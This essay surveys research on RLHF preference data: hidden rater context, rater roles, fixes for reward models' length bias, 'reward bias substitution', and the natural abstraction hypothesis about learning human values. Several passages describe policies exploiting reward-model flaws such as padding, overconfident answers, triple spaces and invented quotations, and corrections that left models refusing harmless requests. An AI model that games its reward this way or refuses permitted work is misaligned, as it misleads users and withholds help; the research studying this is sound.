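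Hidden context can produce a bad result even if no rater makes an error. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students with college admissions. Most of its users are well off and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 units (the amounts are invented). If each user chooses the answer that is better for them, answers that mention the grant lose 80% of the comparisons, even though mentioning it brings an average gain of 3.2 units. The chatbot therefore learns to withhold information that some students badly need.

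Comparisons record which answer someone prefers, but not how much it matters to them. If the poorer students gained only 2 units each, mentioning the grant would cause an average loss of 0.4 units, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't, in general, determine which answer has the higher average benefit.

They also prove that if every pair of answers is equally likely to appear, a reward model instead ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the others. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, under which voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. A rater who did that would be deliberately choosing an answer she doesn't prefer.

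To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data affects how people judge that answer. They tested this on HH-RLHF, whose raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. One version of their model attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the answers themselves when trained only on the helpfulness data, and 77% when trained only on the harmlessness data. The share fell to 53% when the model was trained on both without labels distinguishing them.

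The ranges also helped with safety. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit one. A model that scored each answer near the bottom of its range did so for 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

This method can only detect context that varies. A rater who alternates between hurry and care will make conflicting choices, which widens the ranges, but if every rater always uses length as a shortcut to the same degree, their choices won't conflict. Finding the context also doesn't show which choices to trust. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers chose snacks for the following week and picked unhealthy ones more often in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier. Recording the time of day would explain the difference but wouldn't establish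 whether people should eat apples or chocolate.

### What raters are for

What counts as an error also depends on why developers consult raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Under extension, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Under evidence, they provide information about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. Under authority, they have some right to decide how the system should behave because they represent the public.

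| Role of raters | When a choice is an error | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers would have chosen differently | Overrule the rater |
| Evidence about facts | The choice doesn't match the facts | Use raters with relevant expertise |
| Evidence about a community's preferences | The rater misjudges the community, or misreports her own view in a poll of its members | Use a representative sample or people who know the community well |
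| Authority | Almost never, if the choice is reasonable and the group is representative | Accept the decision |

According to Coyne, developers have used raters in all three ways. The team behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF to follow instructions, wrote that it was aligning the model to the researchers' own preferences, and it screened raters partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. Anthropic largely let the raters for HH-RLHF decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which Coyne classifies as treating their judgments as evidence. One research project let developers choose which groups of people should decide, and in what proportions, which Coyne reads as giving raters authority.

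Coyne recommends different roles for raters depending on the question. For style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, Coyne mainly recommends extension, where raters apply the company's judgment, because companies have a legitimate interest in how their products sound. If length is a matter of style, a rater's preference for long answers is an error whenever the company wants short ones. But extension doesn't prevent padding if the company itself likes it. For factual accuracy, ratings should serve as evidence of what is true, so choosing a confident wrong answer is an error no matter how many raters do it. Politeness may be a matter of style or of offensiveness, which Coyne would judge by community standards. A phrase that one community finds rude may be acceptable in another, and raters from both could be right about their own community.

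A single preference comparison can't separate these roles. A rater who picks a polite but inaccurate answer may be giving good evidence about manners and bad evidence about facts, but the dataset records only one choice. Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate judgements on each quality from raters suited to judge it. This costs more, and developers still have to decide how much each quality should count. Coyne acknowledges that this decision raises the question of roles again.

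Whether a rater's preference is an error can depend heavily on the rater's role. Some Chatbot Arena voters favoured answering toxic requests, and Movva and colleagues relabelled some of these votes before training a reward model. This corrected errors if the voters' role was to extend the developer's judgement or to provide evidence about which answers cause harm, but it overturned their decision if they had authority. Coyne's argument would give them little authority, since people who happen to visit a website are not a representative sample of the public. The same votes from a randomly chosen public panel would be much harder to dismiss as errors.

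## Can an artifact be removed without creating another?

Suppose a developer decides that raters' preference for long answers is mostly an error and wants to remove it from the reward model. The developer can adjust the score, add new training pairs, split the score into parts or change the labels. Each of these can weaken the link between score and length on a test set. It is much harder to show that a policy trained on the corrected score writes better answers and doesn't just exploit a different flaw in the score.

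### Subtracting a fitted length effect

The simplest correction estimates how much length adds to the score and takes it away:

corrected score = r(y) − g · length(y)

Here g is the average rise in score per extra word. If 100 extra words add 0.4, as in the earlier example, g is 0.004 and an answer with 200 extra words loses 0.8.

Correcting for length can replace a bias towards long answers with a bias against them, because useful content also takes words. Suppose 200 extra words usually add 0.8 to the score, of which 0.3 reflects useful advice and 0.5 reflects length alone. The fit attributes all 0.8 to length. After the correction, a long answer with the extra advice only ties with a short one, though it should score 0.3 higher. A long answer that adds only padding scores 0.3 below the short one, though it contains the same advice.

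Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, use a flexible curve instead of a straight line, and assume that true quality doesn't depend on length. In their own tests, training two versions of Llama-3-8B on the corrected scores with direct preference optimisation raised win rates by about 9.5 percentage points on AlpacaEval, an automated comparison that adjusts for length.

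Lamparth and colleagues retested the method on five reward models, using each to pick the best of 64 answers to every prompt. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to all prompts, but rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, among answers to the same prompt. Only differences within a prompt affect which answer wins. Three of the five models had gone from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. On school mathematics problems, the same correction left all five favouring longer answers.

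The correction had mixed and mostly small effects on quality. On AlpacaEval, it made the chosen answers slightly worse for two reward models and slightly better for two others. In mathematics, one model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. A rival method, which removes the internal signal that separates long from short answers to the same prompt, improved the answers chosen by four models on AlpacaEval and worsened those chosen by the fifth. Several of the researchers who ran the retest had developed the rival method.

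### Training on counterfactual pairs

Another approach gives the reward model examples in which length and content vary independently. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) first looks for comparisons that length seems to have decided. For example, a reward model might score a long answer A at 1.5 and a shorter answer B at 1.0. The researchers rewrite A at B's length, keeping its meaning, and the rewrite A′ scores 0.7. The model now ranks B higher, so A's extra words must have decided the original comparison.

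They make several such rewrites of both answers and calculate

F = number of reversed rankings / number of comparisons

If four of six comparisons reverse the original ranking, F is 0.67. The method treats any pair with F above 0.5 as biased by length, and adds the pair A′ and B to the training data with B as the winner. It also adds pairs of equal length in which one answer has lost some of its content, so that the model must judge by content.

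On a policy built from OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model from 2023, this raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 18.97% to 37.18% and made answers shorter. The gain is large, but Lamparth and colleagues note that it comes from a single family of models and has no margin of error. One of the paper's tests of the reward model also used only pairs in which the shorter answer had won, so it couldn't detect a model that preferred short answers too strongly.

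The new label makes B the winner over A′ because the reward model ranks B higher, but no rater has compared the two. If the model underrates A's content, the added pair will reinforce that mistake. Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining, described earlier, avoids this problem for padding by always labeling the padded answer as the loser, but only because they decided beforehand that padding was unwanted.

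### Separate outputs for length and quality

A reward model can also produce two numbers, one for quality and one for length. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, combine them as

score = q(x, y) + w(x) · ℓ(x, y)

where x is the prompt and y the answer. Training pushes the length output ℓ to follow the number of tokens and the quality output q to be uncorrelated with it. The weight w depends only on the prompt. Suppose two answers have the same q, and the longer one's ℓ is higher by 1. If the user asked for a detailed explanation and w is 0.5, the longer answer should win 62% of the time. If the user asked for a single fact and w is 0, the two should tie.

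An earlier method, ODIN, discards the length output, which is equivalent to setting w to 0 for every prompt. Bu and colleagues tested their version against ODIN and against Singhal and colleagues' balancing of the training data, using WebGPT comparisons and the language model Vicuna-7B.

| Correction | Reward model's accuracy | Errors where the longer answer had won | Errors on other pairs | Policy's average length | Policy's wins and losses against no correction |
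|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 tokens | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 tokens | 25% and 45% |
| Length output discarded | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 tokens | 28% and 31% |
| Length output weighted by prompt | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 tokens | 37% and 28% |

Both blunt corrections more than doubled the error rate on pairs where the longer answer had won, which Bu and colleagues call length-sensitive pairs. Some of that increase is automatic, because any reward model that stops favouring length will disagree more often with raters who chose the longer answer. Overall accuracy fell too, but it was measured as agreement with the same raters. If some of their choices were errors, a better reward model should disagree with some of those choices.

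As a separate check, GPT-4o compared each corrected policy with the uncorrected one on length-sensitive prompts. The policy trained on balanced data won 20% of the time and lost 56%, while the prompt-weighted policy won 40% and lost 30%. The prompt-weighted policy also wrote shorter answers than the uncorrected one, so the judge was not simply rewarding length. These results support the idea that length is useful for some prompts and that blunt corrections remove something valuable, but they come from one training run per method.

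### Relabelling or removing examples

Developers can also change the choices themselves. Suppose that refusals of toxic requests win w comparisons and lose l, and a developer reverses k of the losses. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the average advantage that the reward model learns for refusing is roughly

ln((w + k) / (l − k))

With 200 wins and 800 losses, the log-odds of winning are ln(200/800), or −1.39, so the model favours complying. Reversing 400 of the losses raises the log-odds to ln(600/400), or +0.41, and the model no longer favours complying. Deleting those 400 losses instead gives ln(200/400), or −0.69, so the model still favours complying.

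Movva and colleagues tried to remove an artifact from Chatbot Arena's data, where voters had favoured answers that complied with toxic requests. They took the 1,000 pairs in which their automatically discovered refusal feature was strongest and swapped the winner and loser. The reward model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while its scores for other abilities, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error. The relabelling also changed Arena's ranking of chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 rating points, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50.

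The test covered only a reward model, so it is unclear whether a policy trained on the new labels would also refuse harmless requests. There is a real risk that it would. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) gave less weight to some training pairs to make a reward model less sensitive to style. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the model's accuracy on one set of easy safety questions then fell by 44 percentage points. The down-weighted pairs included many in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal, and the model seems to have shifted towards refusing harmless requests.

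### How a correction can move a bias

*Reward Bias Substitution* is about this possibility. Lamparth and colleagues use the name for cases in which correcting one bias changes how the policy uses another, without improving its answers. Their analysis depends on a distinction between two collections of answers:

- The audit distribution is the fixed set of prompts and answers on which a developer measures the reward model and fits the correction.
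- The policy-induced distribution is what the policy writes after training on the reward.

A feature is spurious if changing it while holding the prompt and the other listed features fixed does not affect average true quality in the audit distribution. Length is spurious only if longer answers are no better on average than shorter ones with the same prompt and other listed features. Many real features are partly informative about quality, so this definition may not count them as spurious.

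Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policies trained before and after it. They check whether true quality changed and whether the average level of any other spurious feature changed.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
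| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Whether a correction works can also depend on the audit distribution. For example, a length correction may succeed when fitted to human choices but fail when fitted to an AI judge's choices.

Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much of a feature's estimated effect, or because the feature carried useful information. A developer can distinguish these causes by subtracting different fractions of the estimate. If some partial correction works better than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature was probably useful.

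### A length penalty that damaged accuracy

For a direct test, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion parameters, using a larger public reward model from the Skywork series. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

r(y) − λ · tokens/100

With λ at 8, a 200-token answer loses 16 points. The experiment consisted of 12 training runs, four with different random seeds at each λ value of 0, 4 and 8. The trained models were then tested on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without offering choices, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

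| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 192 tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended. The strongest penalty also made the model more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA, which a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so RLHF alone doesn't explain the change. Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model gave up a correct answer when challenged, did not change significantly.

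Lamparth and colleagues suggest that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and that reward models already score confident answers higher. This is plausible given Leng and colleagues' results, but Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether those higher scores made the policy more confident. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four-fifths of that growth came from a fall in accuracy rather than a rise in confidence. A strong penalty may have harmed the model's recall of facts in some other way.

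The size of the fall is also uncertain. With four seeds, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the strongest penalty is wide, 0.29 to 0.52, but still just below the interval without the penalty, 0.53 to 0.58. The results for λ = 4 are too close to the unpenalised ones to show much. The experiment covers one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it shows that a length penalty can cause this kind of harm, but not how often it does.

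### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the matter

Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing the reward model more thoroughly is not enough to catch such failures, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the test set. They construct four cases that give identical results on the test set but lead to different outcomes after training.

In the construction, answers vary in length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds up all three, although only quality matters. The correction removes length. The three features are uncorrelated in the test set, and the four cases differ only in how the features are correlated, if at all, in the reference model's answers.

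Rewarding length also encourages whatever tends to accompany length in the reference model's answers. If its longer answers tend to be better, a reward for length raises quality, and removing that reward lowers it. With each feature scaled to a standard deviation of 1, removing length from the reward changes the trained policy's averages by

change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / β

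change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality) / β

The table sets β to 1 for simplicity.

| Length and confidence in the reference model | Length and quality in the reference model | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
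| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in every row, so any score computed from them must be the same. Adding more features or questions to the test set wouldn't help, because the missing information is about what the policy writes.

The harmful case in this proof is an odd example of substitution, because confidence falls and the policy relies less on a spurious feature. It still qualifies because the definition counts any change. The theorem doesn't depend on confidence falling. If longer answers in the reference model were less confident instead of more, as one would expect if hedging takes words, confidence would rise and the proof would still work.

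The proof requires the test set to differ from the reference model's own answers. A developer who tests on those answers and knows β can reweight them by exp(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy will write. That estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers the reference model rarely produces.

Tests that only check rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β. For two answers that were equally likely before training, with a score gap of 0.8 and β at 0.1, halving the scores would lower the trained policy's odds of writing the higher-scoring one from about 2,981 to 1 to about 55 to 1.

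A fixed test set can still help developers choose between reward models, but a good score on it doesn't guarantee that a correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which another team trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. Accuracy on a standard test set had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of results when the reward model picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 after reinforcement learning.

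### What would be enough

A matching theorem shows that developers can identify the outcome if they also examine answers from the policies trained before and after the correction, and measure the change in true quality and in every spurious feature on their list. The theorem assumes that scores and features are bounded, that no listed feature duplicates a combination of the others, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. It also assumes that the developer knows which features are spurious and can measure true quality.

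The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by exactly these measurements. Making the measurements is difficult, since developers use reward models precisely where they can't measure true quality directly. Lamparth and colleagues used TriviaQA accuracy as a substitute, and their MMLU results show that a different substitute could easily have missed the harm.

A recommended check is to train briefly with the corrected reward or use it to pick the best of several answers. Developers should try this with at least two starting models and track at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

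### What the survey of published corrections found

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to show that its correction removed one bias without affecting others.

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| True quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality improved, but the work did not measure enough other features | 12 |
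| The evidence did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality | 13 |

For two of the five works with a measured failure, the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own retests. Nobody measured the other features in those five works, so the failures could be overcorrection or substitution. The survey did not find that the corrections in the remaining 25 works had failed, and some of them, including Kim and colleagues' counterfactual pairs, may have worked as intended. Bu and colleagues' prompt-weighted length may also have worked, because their paper counts among the five only for its results with balanced data.

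Clear evidence of substitution in language models therefore comes mainly from the length-penalty experiment. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest other case, a retest of Singhal and colleagues' length penalty. The penalised policy's win rate still declined late in training, which the researchers attributed to overcautious refusals. They showed examples of these refusals but did not measure whether the unpenalised policy refused less.

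### Features that nobody listed

Even the full set of recommended measurements covers only the features on the developer's list. Lamparth and colleagues concede that a clean result means "no substitution within the measured panel" and that the policy may have begun to exploit something else. Correcting several features at once has the same limit. Their method also compares averages, so it can miss a change that makes some answers more confident and others less.

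Some of the missing features would be hard to guess. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for unwanted preferences in the same Skywork reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used for the length-penalty experiment. The model gave higher scores to answers with triple spaces between words and to answers with an invented quotation from a named official. An AI judge preferred the versions without these features. Automated searches like this can add features to the list, but they examine the reward model's scores. A developer still has to check whether a trained policy learns to exploit those features.

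## Why might human values be recoverable from data at all?

Most of these corrections require someone to name the unwanted feature first. That would matter less if a learner already had a concept of what people value and could treat raters' choices as rough evidence about it. The best-known argument that capable learners will have such a concept is the natural abstraction hypothesis of John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he divided it into three claims: many kinds of minds in our world will converge on roughly the same abstractions, those abstractions are mostly the ones people already use, and they mostly consist of information that is relevant at a distance.

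### Why many learners find "tree"

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) uses the concept of a tree as its main example. A simulation of every molecule in a forest could predict everything the trees do, but no part of it would correspond to "tree", so someone would still have to specify which molecules make up a tree. Neural networks trained only to predict their data carry far less information than such a simulation, but they often have a part that responds to trees, perhaps a single neuron or a direction in their internal activity. Networks of different designs, trained on different data, develop such a part independently.

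Wentworth's explanation is that most facts about a tree make no difference far away. The exact position of a molecule in the bark affects the air next to it, but random motion in the air wipes out that effect before it reaches an observer. The tree's height and shape still matter. A summary of what still matters is enough for most predictions, and a network with limited capacity can't carry much more. The simulation keeps track of everything, so it doesn't need a summary.

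Another piece of evidence is that a baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. A one-megabyte image contains 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images, and learning an arbitrary rule for which of them show an apple would take a separate label for each. Wentworth infers that children must already have a short list of likely concepts before they hear the words.

If a language model contained a similar list of concepts that included human values, a modest number of flawed comparisons might be enough to indicate which concept the developer meant. Training might still select the raters' habits instead.

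### Values, or the things people value?

In 2020, Wentworth argued that "human" is a natural abstraction, like "tree". The information in such a concept splits roughly into components, such as how trees branch, and he expected one component of "human" to be what humans value. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. Much of his doubt was about whether the argument works as well for human values as it does for humans themselves.

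He later narrowed the claim, saying in comments that he had meant the things people value and that the essay had explained this poorly. He said he was agnostic about whether "human values" is itself a natural abstraction. He raised his estimate for the narrower claim to at least 85%. His main reason for doubting the broader claim is that values can differ widely between cultures.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives friends, nice-looking trees and British pantomime as examples of things people value. People cared about these long before anyone knew about quantum fields, so a system that learns what people want has to learn their concepts too. People also care about the things themselves, not just how they look. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. If one world contains a genocide that the pictures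 don't show, the person may rank that world equal to one without a genocide, despite strongly preferring the second. Similarly, a rater who can't see the error in a confident answer may rate it as highly as a correct one.

The narrower claim helps less with preference data than the original one. A language model with good concepts of accuracy, courtesy and detail still needs to learn how much of one quality a person would give up for another, and two people who share all three concepts can disagree about that. Movva and colleagues' raters presumably all knew what a list was, but they disagreed about whether they wanted one.

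A concept may also be natural only for learners that deal with people. Many kinds of minds might use the concept of a circle, but only those predicting football matches need the offside rule. Wentworth suspects that niceness is more likely than "human values" to be a natural abstraction, though perhaps only in an environment of mostly human minds. That limit matters less for language models, since people wrote most of the text they learn from.

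### What makes a summary natural

Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to turn this idea into mathematics. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start with two observations, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ, which is something a model uses to explain the observations without observing it directly. They call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

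Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The first condition, mediation, is that the observations are independent once Λ is known, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common. The second, redundancy, is that we can work out Λ from either observation alone. Temperature meets both conditions for two well-separated parts of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer in either part gives the temperature of both, and once we know the temperature, the motion of molecules in one part is almost no help in predicting the motion in the other.

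Natural latents don't always exist. If someone flips a coin of unknown bias twice, the flips are independent given the bias, but a single flip is too little data to estimate the bias. With 1,000 flips divided into two halves, each half gives a good estimate, and the bias is an approximate natural latent. An earlier account by Wentworth and Lorell, also called *Natural Latents*, uses a weaker second condition for more than two observations. It requires only that Λ can be recovered when any one observation is missing.

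The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. If Alice's latent is natural, and X₁ and X₂ are also independent given Bob's latent, then Bob's latent must contain all the information in Alice's. This is because Bob's latent must contain any information that X₁ and X₂ share, and they share Alice's latent, since it can be determined from either one.

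Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since knowing X₁ leaves nothing about it unknown, or he could use X₂. So Alice's latent is certain to be part of Bob's only if it can be recovered from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem still applies when there are small errors. In one example, Carol at first thinks every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. Each batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's result, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

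This result concerns translation between two models and does not prove that different minds will converge on the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuitive argument for convergence. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for what the observations share, so systems with limited capacity should tend to use it. Their examples are mostly gases, coins and dice. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes natural latents as a low-level tool and says that everyday concepts probably combine several of them in more complicated ways. Nobody has shown that human values, or even the things people value, meet the two conditions.

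### An illustration with raters

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss preference data, so this example is only an illustration. Suppose a developer buys 2,000 comparisons from one rater pool. Either the raters share a taste for length and each picks the longer answer 69% of the time, or they have no such taste and each picks it half the time. Everything else about the pool is known.

The developer divides the comparisons into two halves of 1,000. Once we know whether the pool has the taste, the choices in one half don't help us predict those in the other, so mediation holds. Redundancy holds too, because the longer answer should win about 690 times in each half if the taste exists and about 500 times if it doesn't. Chance typically shifts these totals by only about 15, so either half alone is almost certain to show whether the pool has the taste. The taste for length is therefore a natural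 latent of this dataset.

Choices from a real pool of raters would also share other patterns, such as a preference for accurate answers. The natural latent, if there were one, would include all of these along with the preference for length, so a learner that looked for natural latents in this dataset would have no basis for excluding the rater artifact.

Suppose the developer also adds choices from other pools of raters, reports from users a week later about which answers they regretted relying on, and records of everyday behavior, such as how people advise their friends or which paragraphs they skip.

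| Observations | Can each part reveal the first pool's taste for length? | Is the taste a natural latent? |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of one pool's comparisons | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons from two pools with unrelated habits | No, the second pool's choices don't reveal it | No |
| Comparisons from several pools with the same habit | Yes | Yes, or part of one |
| Several pools, later regrets and ordinary conduct | No, if the habit appears only when people rate answers | No |

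In the last row, the taste for length still helps to predict raters' choices, but it can't be inferred from regrets or ordinary conduct, so it no longer meets the redundancy condition. If all the observations have a natural latent, it will be something they share, perhaps how much people want accurate advice. The third row shows why adding more pools may not be enough, since the pools may share a habit. The liking for structured formatting that Movva and colleagues found across datasets may be one such habit.

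The wider set of observations can also mislead a learner. If people trust confident friends as readily as confident chatbots, and never find out when that trust was misplaced, then a weakness for confident tone will appear in their choices, their reported regrets and their conduct. A real value may appear in only one place, as when someone wants complete frankness about an illness but says so only to a chatbot. So being natural in this sense is evidence that a pattern is widely shared, which is different from evidence that it is a value.

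### Natural relative to what?

If adding observations can stop a pattern from being natural, the word "natural" may seem to mean very little. *Abstractions are not Natural* makes this objection, suggesting that for any abstraction, one could build an observer with different senses that would not form it. For instance, an observer that can't detect colour will have no concept of blue.

Wentworth accepts that abstractions depend on data. In the AXRP interview, the host describes a house with two antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth agrees that observers on different sides of the house would form different abstractions of it. Elsewhere he says that people who have never seen snow probably have no concept of it, but would quickly recognise it as a distinct thing if they moved somewhere snowy. Their concept of snow depends on what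 they have seen, but its boundary isn't arbitrary.

Raters' taste for length is similar. Anyone who studies the comparisons closely enough will find it, so calling it an artifact doesn't mean it is imaginary. In "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern in data is real if it allows a more compact description than listing the data bit by bit. Writing down which answer won in 10,000 comparisons takes 10,000 bits. If the longer answer won 69% of the time, someone who knows which answers were longer can record the winners in about 8,930 bits. Even the 55.7% rate in WebGPT would save about 180 bits over its 19,600 comparisons. The preference for length is real in both cases by Dennett's standard, but it is still an open question what the pattern represents.

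Wentworth and Lorell apply a similar test to values in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. They suggest that a person's values are "a thing" to the extent that the reward signals in their brain can be described compactly as the product of one consistent valuation. They call this an empirical claim and accept that a sceptic would be right if the signals did not compress well in this way.

They also suggest how a learner could separate values from interference. If half of a television picture turns solid blue, viewers conclude that the set is faulty, because televisions often fail like that and objects rarely turn into blue squares. Similarly, someone who feels a rush from a drug can attribute it to the drug without concluding that their values have changed. A learner with enough information about how raters work might attribute an apparent preference for longer responses to the raters' hurry.

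However, a commenter on the essay points out that some people say they simply like the drug. Whether people describe its pull as interference or as something they want may depend on what they already approve of. The same problem arises with raters, because we can't tell from a compact description of everything people do which parts to count as values. A developer who adds regrets to the data because they seem closer to people's values is already making the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is unavoidable.

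### A heap of evolved drives

Wentworth argues in *Alignment By Default* that human motives could have a simple summary, though there is no obvious reason to expect one. Evolution kept whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, which left us with motives as varied as hunger, jealousy and curiosity. He compares them to trees, which also evolved and have extraordinarily complicated biochemistry, yet "tree" is a simple concept that many learners find.

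This shows that something internally complicated can have a simple summary, but the comparison is weaker for what the summary omits. Few people mind if a concept of "tree" leaves out the exact pattern of the bark. A summary of human values could predict nearly everything people ask a chatbot for and still omit something they would badly miss, such as the right to refuse medical treatment, because the subject rarely comes up. And if people have no inner rational agent with consistent preferences, as Infante and colleagues argue, even a complete summary of their drives may not settle which of two answers is better.

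### Concepts that depend on the valuer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, raised a different objection in 2024. He expects an AI's concepts to resemble ours for purely predictive matters, such as electrons, but to differ more when they concern possible actions. He expects them to differ most when they are reflective, meaning that they depend on the mind doing the thinking. His example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". Whether something is easy depends on how much effort it takes, and an AI with nothing like human effort may have no such concept. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective, since their boundaries depend on facts about the people who hold them.

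Some human values are plausibly defined at least partly in terms of the person who holds them, such as those concerning pain, happiness and control over one's own future. By contrast, a robot that wanted as little blue in the world as possible could define its goal almost entirely in terms of things outside itself.

In a reply about a year and a half later, Wentworth agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" in its own thinking the way a person does. But he suggested that "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural concept for predicting people, even for a mind quite unlike ours. For example, a model doesn't get bored by padding, but it needs some representation of what bores people to predict which articles they finish. Human text also contains apologies, regrets and broken resolutions, which are easier to predict with some idea of what people would want on reflection.

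This answers part of the objection, because an AI can have a concept of boredom without ever being bored. But it would have the concept as a fact about people, which wouldn't give it any reason to act on their behalf. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* similarly distinguishes tracking "quoted human concepts" from building a system's own goals out of them. The reply also works better for common reactions than for rare ones, because text contains a lot of evidence about what bores people and much less about what they would want after reflecting on a situation nobody has faced.

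### Too many candidates

Even if learners find natural concepts, several of them might fit the phrase "human values". Someone who wants to predict people has reason to track their choices, their stated principles and what they would endorse after long reflection, and these don't always agree. Wentworth's *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025) separates two of the candidates, arguing that people use "goodness" and "human values" for different concepts. The researcher Charlie Steiner has argued that having several candidates is a problem for the whole approach, because a learner could find a natural concept that isn't the one we wanted.

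*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others, and that the most natural one here may be a minimal model containing what the different models of human values have in common. Most learners might then find that model, since the others imply it. But commenters asked how it could be used. Suppose that a rater's choices, later regrets and stated principles all favour accuracy, but disagree about courtesy and length. The minimal model would include only the preference for accuracy, so training a policy on it would not encourage politeness. The author thinks that such a model would be safe for a powerful system to optimise, but gives no argument for this.

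Wentworth and Lorell's theorem shows that two natural latents of the same observations, divided in the same way, must contain the same information. There can still be several candidates for human values because they summarise different observations. A model fitted to quick choices may learn what attracts people at a glance, while a model fitted to choices and later regrets may learn something closer to what they endorse. The theorem doesn't specify which observations to collect, so a developer who wants one concept and not the other has to decide.

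### How values explain one another

A learner also has to know what people would think of things they have never encountered. De Font-Reaulx (2023), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem, and argues that the structure of human values makes the problem easier than it looks. We can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, though most of us have never met the cousin or seen how they react to scorpions. We infer it from other things nearly everyone values, such as health.

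De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

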